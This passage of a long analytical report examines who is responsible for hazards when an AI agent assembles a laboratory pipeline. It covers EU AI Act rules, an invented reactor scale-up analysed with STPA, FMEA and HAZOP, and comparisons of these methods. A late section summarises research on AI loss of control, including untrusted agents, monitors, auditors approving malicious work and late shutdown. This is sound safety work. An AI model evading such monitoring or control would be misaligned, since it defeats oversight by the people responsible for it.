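- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

In each case the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help must include, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

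Like the treatment of integrators in aviation, cars and medicine, the rule makes whoever creates the new use answer for it. The list of limitations and failure modes contains the kind of information that the scaling tool's certificate lacked. But the rule applies only if the result is a high-risk system, and a pipeline that makes a research chemical doesn't obviously belong to any of the listed areas.

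The 2026 amendments also clarify when an AI system counts as a safety component of a product. Under Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation or convenience. An agent sold to automate laboratory work would therefore lack a safety function, even if one of its mistakes could injure someone.

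### Tools under an open licence, and research

Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a tool, service or component for a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

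Suppliers are exempt if they make their tools public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tools are general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages developers of exempt tools to publish documentation such as model cards and data sheets, but does not require it. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since volunteers might stop publishing a free program if they had to sign an agreement with every company that used it. But it also means that the developer of an open-source scaling tool has no duty under Article 25 to mention heat, even when a high-risk system uses the tool.

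Written agreements also suit a fixed pipeline much better than an assembled one. A company that uses the same six tools every day can negotiate with six suppliers. An agent that selects from thousands of tools while it works would need agreements with every possible supplier beforehand, or a catalogue whose operator had already made those agreements on users' behalf.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service specifically and solely for scientific research and development. The exclusion remains in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended Act (2026). Other AI systems are still covered when researchers use them, according to a recital in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the Act.

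Whether the Act applies therefore depends on what the system was made for. An agent developed solely to run experiments could be outside the Act, while a general-purpose assistant doing the same work for the same chemist would remain inside it, even though both could operate the same robot and cause the same accident. Being covered may not change much, because the Commission states that the Act imposes no obligations on systems with minimal or no risk.

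The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. They were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the dates have been amended to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives 2 August 2028 for the full roll-out.

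### Where the AI Act leaves a gap

If the reactor pipeline is excluded as research or is not high-risk, the AI Act gives nobody a duty to look for hazards of the whole pipeline. The toolmakers need no agreement with the chemist, and neither the chemist nor the institution has a duty under the Act to analyse the pipeline before running it. Article 25 has no separate role for a catalogue. If the underlying model is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the Act requires its provider to manage that risk, which may include considering how agents use the model. This duty does not require the provider to examine one laboratory's reactor.

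Other laws may fill part of this gap. Employers in the EU have a general duty to assess risks to their workers, whether or not the equipment uses AI. This is a good reason to make the institution the duty holder when a pipeline can injure someone in its laboratory. The duty is less useful when a false result misleads someone outside the institution.

The institution is also the strongest candidate on practical grounds. It still exists after the pipeline has finished, it can restrict access to the robot, and it can give a named person the time and authority to refuse a run. The chemist would still have to provide the recipe and the intended volume. For a pipeline that only searches databases, the user can reasonably hold the duty alone, as long as anyone who later acts on the result knows how much it has been checked.

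Responsibility is harder to assign when the user and the equipment belong to different organisations. A remote laboratory might run experiments for customers whose agents send the instructions. The customer would know where the recipe came from and how the agent scaled it, while the laboratory would know the vessel. Their contract would have to specify who calculates the cooling margin, what information the other side must provide, and who can stop the run if that information is missing.

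## How would a hazard analysis of an assembled pipeline go, step by step?

A remote laboratory and its customer cannot agree on who calculates the cooling margin until someone realises that it needs calculating. STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, is meant to identify such needs in advance. It has four steps. The analyst first defines the losses and hazards, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, then looks for commands that could create a hazard, and finally works out why a controller might give them.

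The following analysis illustrates the four steps using the invented reactor pipeline, in which an agent scales a recipe from 10 mL to 2 litres. No laboratory has run this pipeline, and the new details, such as where the thermometer's readings go, are also invented.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

The laboratory that owns the robot is the natural choice to do the analysis, so the system is whatever that laboratory can control: the robot and its reactor, the room, the agent's permissions and the choice of tools. The published paper and the people who maintain the tools are outside the system boundary, although the laboratory can decide which version of a tool it uses.

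The losses are:

- L1: injury to a person
- L2: damage to the laboratory
- L3: a false result that someone acts on

Two hazards could lead to them:

- H1: The reactor's contents release heat faster than the vessel removes it (L1, L2).
- H2: The laboratory's record of a run differs from what happened in the reactor (L3).

H2 covers cases where nobody gets hurt. A batch that overheats and then cools may contain a different product, and a chemist who trusts the record may publish a result that the recorded conditions would not have produced.

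Neither hazard description includes a tool, because a faulty tool would be a cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas also advise against the word "unsafe", because someone who reads "the reactor is in an unsafe state" still doesn't know what to look for.

The analyst reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint. The vessel must remove heat faster than the reaction releases it, and the record must match the run. A constraint can also cover what happens if a hazard occurs anyway. If the contents start to overheat, there must be some way to detect it and limit the harm. The analyst leaves the method open at this stage, because an analyst who writes "install a temperature cut-out" may never consider adding the reagent slowly, which might also work.

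This step is weak because H1 is on the list only because somebody thought of heat. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, suggest finding hazards by brainstorming with experts or using an older method such as HAZOP. Leveson and Thomas point out that hazards are often very similar within an industry, so analysts can reuse a list. A chemical manufacturer's list would almost certainly include an overheating reactor. A laboratory whose robot has only ever mixed salt solutions might not have thought of it, and its analysts would then spend the other three steps looking for the causes of the wrong hazards.

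### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram with the highest authority at the top and the physical process at the bottom. Downward arrows show commands, and upward arrows show feedback. In the example, the laboratory's safety officer sets limits for the chemist doing the research. The chemist gives the agent a task, the agent commands the robot, and the robot's built-in controller runs the reactor's pumps, stirrer and coolant.

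The extractor and the scaling tool belong at the side of this diagram because they have no authority over the robot. The recipe passes through them on its way to the robot, but they only respond to the agent's calls, and the agent alone sends the command "start the run". Their maintainers belong further out, and can change a tool without telling the laboratory.

Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. In one of their examples, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it has to know when the aircraft is skidding. It can work this out from the speed of the wheels. The following table applies the same reasoning to the reactor.

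| Controller | What it commands | What it has to know | Feedback it gets | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Which equipment agents may use, and within what limits | Which reactions people plan to run, and at what volume | Accident reports | Notice of planned runs |
| Researcher | The agent's task; can refuse a call | The full chain of tools and the heat of the reaction | One proposed call at a time | A view of the whole chain; the heat of the reaction |
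| Agent | Calls to the tools; "start the run" | The largest volume anyone has tested, the cooling margin and the reactor's temperature | Quantities from the tools; "run in progress" from the robot | All three |
| Robot's controller | Pumps, stirrer and coolant | Volumes, temperature and the limits for this reaction | Pump and thermometer readings | The limits for this reaction |
| Tool maintainers | Each tool's code and default settings | Who uses the tool, and for what | Bug reports | Notice that a robot depends on the tool |

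Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the structure can expose a flaw. A controller may be able to give a command without the feedback it needs to do so safely, or feedback may go to something that can't act on it. This pipeline has both problems. The agent can start the run without information about the cooling margin, and the thermometer's readings go to a controller that nobody has programmed to respond to them.

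An arrow on the diagram shows only that a channel exists. The researcher may have the power to refuse a call, for example, but never use it.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Next, the analyst asks when each command would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action, and the table applies them to "start the run". In this example, the robot keeps adding reagent as long as the agent's command is in force.

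| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | None found, because a reaction that hasn't started releases no heat | None |
| Given | U1: The agent starts the run when the batch is too large for the vessel to cool | H1 |
| Given | U2: The agent starts the run when the same run is already under way | H1, H2 |
| Given | U3: The agent starts the run when the robot's settings differ from the published recipe | H1, H2 |
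| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | U4: The agent starts the run before the coolant has reached its working temperature | H1 |
| Ended too late | U5: The agent leaves the command in force after the contents have passed the planned temperature | H1 |
| Ended too soon | U6: The agent ends the command, which also stops the coolant, while unreacted reagent remains in the vessel | H1 |

U6 is easy to overlook, because stopping feels like the safe choice. Whether it is safe depends on what else the robot switches off.

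Each entry gives the controller, the command and the actual conditions that make the command dangerous. An entry such as "The agent starts the run when it wrongly believes that the batch is small" would confuse the action with its cause, which the analyst looks for in step 4. An entry stays in the table even if there is a safeguard. If the robot had a temperature cut-out, for example, U1 would stay because the cut-out might not work and nobody would want the agent to rely on it.

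An empty row is a valid finding. Baumgart and Punnekkat analysed a quarry where a person can take remote control of any of the driverless vehicles that carry rock. If the operator's request for control is lost, no hazard follows directly. But if the fleet's computer commands a vehicle to switch to remote control without a request, the vehicle may move with nobody controlling it. In their first session on this simplified case, they identified 15 unsafe control actions.

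Leveson and Thomas say the four kinds are provably complete, meaning every unsafe command belongs to one of them. Even if they are right, this covers only the kinds, and the analyst still has to think of the conditions. U1 is in the table because H1 mentions heat, which leads the analyst to ask when starting a run would release more heat than the vessel can remove. Answering "when the batch is too large" takes some knowledge of chemistry.

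Reversing an entry gives a rule for its controller. For U1, the rule is that the agent must not start the run when the batch is too large for the vessel to cool. This rule is correct, but the agent has no means of following it, so the analyst needs to continue.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action occurs, or how a correct command can still lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe command: the controller fails physically, it has poor decision rules, it receives an unsafe command from another controller, or its model of the process is wrong. They warn against simply listing causes such as "thermometer failure", because a list makes it easy to overlook how several causes combine.

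In the reactor example, a footnote in the paper might say that the recipe was tested only at 10 mL. The extractor leaves the footnote out because its specification covers only quantities. The agent can calculate from the volumes that the recipe makes 10 mL, but it can't tell whether anyone has successfully made more. It starts the 2-litre run, which is U1.

Restoring the footnote might not help. If nothing in the agent's instructions or working text connects volume with cooling, the agent may check that the robot can dose 2 litres and then go ahead. A language model may well raise the problem unprompted, having learned about it from chemistry texts, but the laboratory can't count on this. The fault here is in the agent's decision rules, so a better extractor would not correct it.

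U5 can happen even with a perfect thermometer. Suppose the robot's controller writes a temperature to a file every second but answers the agent's queries with "run in progress", whether or not the run is overheating. The agent takes this to mean that everything is normal and lets the robot keep adding reagent while the contents heat up.

A software update could cause U3, even with a batch that the vessel can normally cool. Suppose the researcher settles for 1 litre, where the margin is 1.08. The reaction runs at 60 °C, and the paper specifies coolant at 10 °C, the only temperature the robot needs to be given. The extractor's maintainers then release a version that returns temperatures in Fahrenheit by default, and document the change. The agent receives the number 50 and passes it to the robot, which works in Celsius.

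Heat flows through the vessel's wall at a rate roughly proportional to the temperature difference across it. That difference is now 10 degrees instead of 50, so the vessel loses heat at a fifth of the intended rate and the margin drops to about 0.22. Even the original 10 mL batch would have had a margin of only 1. The record will also be wrong if the laboratory copies the coolant temperature from the paper.

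A slow network could lead to U2. The agent sends "start the run" for a 1-litre batch, but the robot's acknowledgement arrives late. The agent gets a time-out error, concludes that the command failed, and sends it again. The robot adds a second litre to the same vessel, making a 2-litre batch with a margin of 0.85, although the agent never asked for more than 1 litre at a time.

In other scenarios the agent gives the right command and the reactor overheats anyway, perhaps because its cooling system has deteriorated. Cooling had deteriorated at Synthron, a paint-additive maker in North Carolina, where an explosion in 2006 killed one worker and injured 14. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Final CSB Report on Synthron Explosion Finds Inadequate Safety Controls* describes no evidence that anyone had cleaned the water side of the reactor's condenser in 30 years. The condenser was supposed to carry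 away the reaction's heat, but scale, rust and sediment had probably reduced its cooling capability by at least 25 per cent.

### A limit of 1.25 litres

The most useful constraint for this recipe is a number. The cooling margin shrinks with the cube root of the volume, so if the original experiment had volume V₀ and margin M₀, keeping the margin above 1 requires

V < V₀ × M₀³ = 10 mL × 125 = 1.25 litres.

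The agent must not start a batch of 1.25 litres or more unless someone has recalculated the cooling, to account for a colder coolant or slower dosing, for example. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the same reason for caution. It recommends considering the effect of scale whenever a company increases the quantities in a process, as well as when it moves from a laboratory to a factory.

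The limit is sensitive to errors in the original margin, because it depends on the cube of that margin. If the margin was 4.5 instead of 5, the limit falls to about 0.91 litres. If the cooling system has lost a quarter of its capacity, like the condenser at Synthron, the limit falls to about 0.53 litres. A laboratory that wanted a margin of at least 2, to allow for such errors, could make only about 0.156 litres.

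The formula also assumes that only the batch size changes, so the 1.25-litre limit holds only if the proportions and the order of adding ingredients stay the same. When Synthron's managers needed about 12 per cent more product than usual, they put nearly all the extra monomer, the reactive ingredient, into the reactor at the start instead of adding it gradually later. They were also short of one solvent and replaced only half of the missing amount, using one with a higher boiling point. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), these changes raised the reaction's maximum heat output to at least 2.3 times that of the standard recipe. Someone checking only the volume would have considered these changes minor.

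Another limit, on how full the vessel can be, would help if the reaction still ran out of control. The University of Illinois advises its chemists to use a vessel with at least twice the volume of everything they add, including anything they might need to stop the reaction. A batch just under 1.25 litres would therefore need a vessel of at least about 2.5 litres.

### Who enforces each constraint

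STPA ties each constraint to a controller. One possible assignment for the reactor is:

| Safety constraint | Controller | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the original cooling margin, or measure it before the first large run | Researcher | The agent has no information about cooling |
| Do not start this recipe at 1.25 litres or more without a new cooling calculation | Agent | A batch too large to cool |
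| Reject any run that arrives without a volume limit or exceeds it | Robot's controller | The agent forgets or ignores the limit |
| Report the temperature to the agent; stop the reagent, but not the coolant, if the reading is too high or missing | Robot's controller | Overheating that the agent can't detect |
| Carry out each numbered run only once | Robot's controller | A repeated command |
| Return a unit with every number, and announce any change of default | Tool maintainers | A misread temperature |
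| Block a changed tool from use with the robot until someone has rechecked it | Safety officer | An update that nobody at the laboratory noticed |
| Have the cooling system inspected regularly | Safety officer | A gradual loss of cooling |

Some of these overlap on purpose. The laboratory has no authority over the tool maintainers and can't rely on them to announce a change, so the safety officer has to be able to block a changed tool. The agent shouldn't be solely responsible for the volume limit, because most of the scenarios begin with information the agent lacks. The robot's controller is better suited to a final check, but it can't distinguish a salt solution from a reaction that gives off heat. The limit therefore has to come with the recipe, which requires the researcher to supply the margin.

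### The same tools under FMEA

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the system's components, asks how each could fail, and traces the effect of each failure on the system. Many versions also score how severe and how likely each failure is. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson says that FMEA is older than most traditional hazard analysis methods, which date mainly from the 1960s. Systems then consisted of electromechanical parts with fairly simple interactions. Testing could remove most design errors, so the remaining problems were mainly random hardware failures, which FMEA is well suited to finding.

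A short FMEA of the reactor pipeline might look like this.

| Component | Possible failure | Effect | What happened in the 2-litre run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Misreads a quantity | The recipe is wrong | No failure: every quantity matched the paper |
| Scaling tool | Multiplies incorrectly | The proportions are wrong | No failure: it multiplied everything by 200 |
| Robot's pumps | Deliver too much reagent | The reaction releases more heat | No failure: the doses were accurate |
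| Thermometer | Sticks at one reading | Overheating goes unnoticed | No failure: the readings were correct |
| Cooling system | Stops or becomes fouled | Heat builds up | No failure: it worked at its rated capacity |

The reactor overheated even though none of the failures in the table occurred. Each of them could still cause an accident on another day, so the laboratory would be right to guard against them.

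FMEA would do better on some of the other scenarios. It would find the fouled cooling system at once, and probably the late acknowledgement, if the analyst counted the network as a component. It would be less likely to find the change to Fahrenheit, because the new version of the extractor works as documented. It would probably also miss the temperature reading that never reaches the agent, since nobody specified that the robot should send one.

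A skilled analyst could still catch the scale-up hazard by defining a component's function more broadly. The cooling system did not fail if its function is to circulate coolant at a certain rate, but it did if its function is to remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it. With the second definition, the analyst would naturally ask at what volume the failure happens. But that definition is the safety constraint for the whole reactor, and the cooling system's manufacturer couldn't have written it without knowing the reaction. An analyst who uses it would already be looking at the system as a whole.

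### What a HAZOP team would ask

Chemical companies often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the process part by part and considers how a quantity such as flow, temperature or pressure might depart from what the designers intended. Its members ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it, or none.

Whether asking "What if more?" catches a 200-fold scale-up depends on which volume the team regards as intended. If they start from the published recipe, 2 litres is far more than intended, and someone will probably ask about heat. But if they start from the agent's plan, 2 litres is the intended volume, and "more" means 3 litres. They might still find the problem by asking about a higher temperature, because they would then have to list the possible causes of overheating, including a batch too large for the vessel to cool.

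An explosion at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, suggests that a HAZOP can help with this kind of problem. The company developed its process for making a petrol additive in a one-litre reactor. One of its owners ran about 110 test batches, which sometimes needed heating but never cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, more than 9,000 times as much. If the two vessels had the same shape, the cube-root rule implies that this increase would divide the cooling margin by about 21. The large reactor did need cooling, and in December 2007 it exploded during the 175th batch, killing four people and injuring 32.

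One of T2's design consultants had identified the need for a HAZOP, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2009) found no evidence that the company ever carried one out. The Board judged that a comprehensive HAZOP would probably have identified the limits of the cooling system and the need to test how the reaction released heat.

However, the T2 explosion followed a failure of the cooling system, so it is not purely a case of scale-up. The system had no backup, and the Board listed several single faults that could have disabled it, such as a blocked pipe or a water valve that failed to open. An FMEA would normally include faults like these. It would have been less likely to uncover a second, more violent reaction between the sodium and the solvent, which began above 390 °F (199 °C). Laboratory tests had never gone above 380 °F.

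A formal review can still miss a serious hazard. An explosion at Morton International in New Jersey injured nine workers in 1998. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had analysed the hazards of the process twice, five years apart, without considering a runaway reaction either time. As a result, the production vessel did not have enough cooling capacity. A team using STPA could make the same mistake by leaving H1 off its list.

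STPA can also miss hazards that arise only from a combination of commands. In the example of the two reactors that share a chiller, starting one run is safe but starting both isn't. Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that STPA can't find such combinations because it examines one command at a time. They also argue that it suits fixed, self-contained systems better than groups of independent systems.

Their first criticism seems too strong. Leveson and Thomas allow an entry's conditions to include earlier commands and the state of the process, so an analyst could write "the agent starts the run while another reactor is using the chiller". But the four kinds of unsafe control action give the analyst no particular reason to think of the other reactor. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding a formal model of the systems' states. They used Petri nets, diagrams of how connected processes change state,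 to find cases in which the systems had inconsistent information about the overall situation.

### What the analysis needed

All of these methods depend on knowing what the system consists of, but an assembled pipeline has no final design to analyse until the agent has chosen its tools. The analyst could draw the control structure in step 2 because the example fixed the tools and their connections. If the agent replaced the scaling tool with a short program of its own, or passed the run to a second agent, the analyst would have to redraw part of the diagram and look for new scenarios.

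The analyst must also know what the pipeline is for. "Start the run" is harmless for 2 litres of salt solution and dangerous for 2 litres of this recipe. An analyst who knew only that an agent could operate the robot could write "the batch is too large for the vessel to cool", but could not calculate the 1.25-litre limit.

Finally, a hazard analysis can take weeks of expert work. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, a team of eight spent three weeks and about 300 person-hours analyzing a new automated process at a manufacturing plant. The team included experts on the process's engineering, operation and maintenance. Leveson and Thomas report that most of the time in such projects usually goes into learning how the system works, and about a quarter into answering technical questions that nobody had considered. The reactor pipeline is much simpler than a factory, but an agent could assemble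 it in minutes, and the next job might need a different pipeline.

A laboratory could do part of the analysis once and reuse it. The robot, the reactor, the room and the safety officer stay the same from job to job, and Leveson and Thomas say an analysis can begin with as little as one controller, one command and one process. The laboratory could therefore analyse "start the run" in advance and keep V < V₀ × M₀³ as a standing rule. But until someone chose a recipe, it could not fill in V₀ and M₀ or foresee that the recipe would give off gas as well as heat. Someone would have to consider each new recipe before the robot mixed it. In the example, the only candidates are the chemist, who typed one sentence, and the agent, which has no model of cooling.

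## Do systems methods find hazards that other methods miss?

Whoever checks a new recipe before the robot mixes it will have limited time, so it matters whether STPA finds more hazards than a quicker method. The reactor example can't settle this, because it describes an accident without a failure, the kind STPA's developers had in mind. Comparisons on real systems are a better test, although STPA's developers produced many of the most favourable ones.

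### Comparisons by STPA's developers

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas refer to many comparisons between STPA and older methods, including FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more. The extra causes often involved software or did not involve any failure.

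*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises two comparisons in which Leveson took part. The first examined the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station. Its engineers had already analysed it with fault trees. The STPA team found the same causes of loss and others in the software, the system design and the integration of the parts. The second examined a procedure for changing altitude over oceans. The STPA team wrote 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. Leveson and a US Air Force major reported a similar result for the warning system of the UH-60MU helicopter, which other engineers had analysed separately by traditional methods.

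These results are good evidence that STPA can add to a finished analysis, but weaker evidence that it is the better method, because analysts often find something new when they look at a system a second time, whatever method they use. Also, some of the analysts had developed STPA and knew it unusually well.

People new to the method can use it too. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes seminars and workshops for 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Participants found real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. They had expert help, because Thomas led the project and co-wrote the Handbook with Leveson.

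### Independent comparisons

A fairer comparison would give both analysts the same documents and keep each from seeing the other's results. Sulaman and colleagues came close to this in a study of a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One of them had applied STPA to the system for an earlier paper. Another, with 20 years of industry experience, then did an FMEA from the same documents without reading the STPA results.

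The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. (Most of them are what the Handbook would call unsafe control actions or causes, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 hazards were common to both methods, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. Their own list, however, shows 11 STPA hazards with no FMEA match. The discrepancy arises because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. With each match counted once, there are 30 distinct hazards:

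| Found by | Number of hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

Three of the hazards that only STPA found involve the car braking when it doesn't need to. Those that only FMEA found include an attacker who impersonates a measuring device and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which received one of the highest risk scores in the analysis. Both methods found software hazards, although STPA's developers had argued that traditional methods can't identify software errors. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for signals that arrive late or not at all.

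The eight hazards that only FMEA found are a counterexample to the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. The study used one analyst per method, so it can't rule out that STPA missed these hazards because of the analyst rather than the method. The same doubt applies to the 11 hazards that the FMEA analyst missed.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) used groups to reduce the influence of individuals. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS, the collision avoidance system involved at Überlingen. After two hours of training in each method, each group used STPA on one system, FMEA on another and a fault tree on the third. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the software safety requirements each group wrote,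 not the hazards it found.

| Average per task | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" of requirements | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Recall normally means the share of a known set that somebody finds. The three figures in the first row add up to exactly 1, which would be very unlikely if groups had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each shared one once. So the "recall" appears to be each method's share of everything the groups wrote. It shows that the STPA groups wrote more requirements, but not whether they found what the others found or whether the extra ones were important.

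On these averages, the STPA groups wrote about 36 per cent more requirements than the FMEA groups but took about 23 per cent longer, so they wrote about 10 per cent more per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that the sample was small and that students may not represent professionals. Their research group was developing software for STPA, though they did not invent the method.

Other reviewers have also judged STPA favourably. Teikari reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014 and noted that, in some systems, STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favoured STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which analysts examine what happens when each function of a system goes wrong.

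The nuclear industry's trials support a more cautious view. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, sponsored a comparison of six approaches. According to the NRC, the presenters said that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several, including STPA and two forms of FMEA. EPRI also ran a blind study on a system that injects coolant into a reactor at high pressure. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the study as a test of which methods could identify the accident. This is a better test than counting hazards, because an analyst can't improve the score by writing a longer list.

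These comparisons support using both STPA and an equipment check in the reactor laboratory. They don't show how much either method would find in a scientific pipeline, because all the systems studied were vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft or industrial plants with a fixed design.

### Use on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, made an early attempt to adapt STPA to AI. They applied it to a linear regression program being developed in the Netherlands to predict sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system and an image generation system. They concluded that the main steps carried over with a few adaptations, and wrote a guide for people without safety training. The benefits they claim include finding hazards that build up from several minor problems and tracing each harm to someone who can reduce it. They based these claims on their own experience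 of the three analyses and did not run a second method on the same systems.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can read and write code, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The main loss was theft of the company's intellectual property, and the safeguards included automated monitors and a human auditor. Mylius started from an existing outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The unsafe control actions he identified included a team shutting the agent down too late and an auditor approving malicious work.

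Both could occur even when the monitor works, so testing the monitor alone might miss them. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. He compares STPA with the workshops and expert discussions that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks, and recommends it as a complement to existing checks.

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. The prompts cover each part of a control loop, such as the controller's decision rules, its model of the process and its sensors. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated them on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They acknowledge that their framework covers one simple kind of control system and doesn't yet deal with several AI agents, mixed human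 and AI controllers, or systems without a single controller. Analysts would therefore need more than these prompts for a pipeline that passes work between agents.

The broadest of these analyses is Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. It concerns a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents, and it uses three methods:

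- STECA, which looks for gaps in an early description of a system, produced about 50 findings. For example, the public documents named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict the agent.
- STPA identified hazards such as safeguards that no longer match what the model can do. It also showed that a correct intervention can fail because it comes too late.
- FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work combine, suggested that safeguards could gradually weaken without any single failure.

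Carlucci and colleagues note that an AI company may have assigned these responsibilities internally without publishing them. The finding about delay also applies to a laboratory. If an alarm takes 30 minutes to reach a chemist and the robot finishes adding reagent in 10, the chemist can't stop the dosing, even if everyone acts correctly.

Carlucci and colleagues set aside fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA on methodological grounds without trying them. Their paper therefore supports the claim that a systems analysis covers matters that tests of a model alone leave out. It is still unclear whether a good HAZOP team would also have noticed the missing authority to pause. These papers are not entirely independent evidence, because Fillingham co-wrote two of them and Barrett and colleagues thank Mylius for his advice.

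None of the four papers analyses a scientific pipeline. The agents that Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues describe come closest because they also choose their own steps, but they work inside one company with fixed safeguards and a security staff.

### No proof that the list is complete

A long list of hazards can give an analyst false confidence. NRC staff raised this concern about applications that rely heavily on the claim that STPA has found every significant hazard. The reactor analysis showed that covering all four kinds of unsafe control action doesn't guarantee a complete list of hazards.

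The car study allows a rough estimate of how much both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Here the FMEA analyst found 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, and the STPA analyst had also found 11 of those 19. If STPA found the same proportion of all hazards, the total would be

22 × 19 / 11 = 38,

which leaves 8 that neither analyst found. The estimate assumes that the two analysts worked independently and that all hazards were equally easy to find. If some were hard for everyone, the true total is probably higher. If the methods tend to find different kinds of hazard, it could be lower.

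An STPA analysis can't be shown to have found every hazard. Defenders of STPA usually reply that the same is true of FMEA and HAZOP, which is a fair point when comparing methods but doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a run is safe. A laboratory therefore still needs safeguards against hazards the analysis missed. For example, a temperature cut-out works whatever causes the overheating.

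### Dependence on the analyst

Two competent analysts can draw different control structures for the same system and so identify different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues concede this about their own work, but reply that although these methods still rely on an analyst's judgements, they let other people inspect those judgements. For example, a reviewer can see that the reactor diagram has no arrow carrying the temperature back to the agent.

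The reviewer also has to know what a good analysis looks like. The NRC staff said in 2021 that they lacked criteria for judging an STPA or the people who perform it. Their seminars did not replace a full 80-hour training course, and the project's report recommends practice with an experienced facilitator. Few laboratories that use an agent only for occasional experiments would have such a facilitator.

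One remedy is to make the method more formal. Sandia National Laboratories published a mathematical structure for STPA because analysts had been applying it without rigorous procedures. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) responds to users who find the search for unsafe control actions systematic but find the final step, which explains why those actions occur, ad hoc. He reports that a formal version of that step is more repeatable and often reveals unknown flaws, but takes longer to teach because it adds steps and rules.

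### No probabilities

STPA has no step for ranking scenarios by likelihood. In the car study, the FMEA analyst scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores. The failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, while the attack on a measuring device scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. A laboratory with 60 scenarios and one afternoon to review them might want such a ranking.

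But the scores can mislead. Sulaman and colleagues cite the attack, whose low probability concealed a potentially severe outcome that the designers still had to prevent. Probabilities are even harder to justify for a new kind of AI system. Carlucci and colleagues rejected quantitative modelling of loss of control partly because there were no past catastrophes to estimate a rate from. There is also no record of how often an agent's newly invented three-tool chain overheats a reactor.

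Thomas's NRC report suggests combining the two approaches by using STPA to find what can go wrong, then using those findings to inform estimates of likelihood. Some parts of the pipeline already have good figures, such as the failure rate of a pump. For the rest, the laboratory could rank scenarios by how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could still stop it.

### Cost

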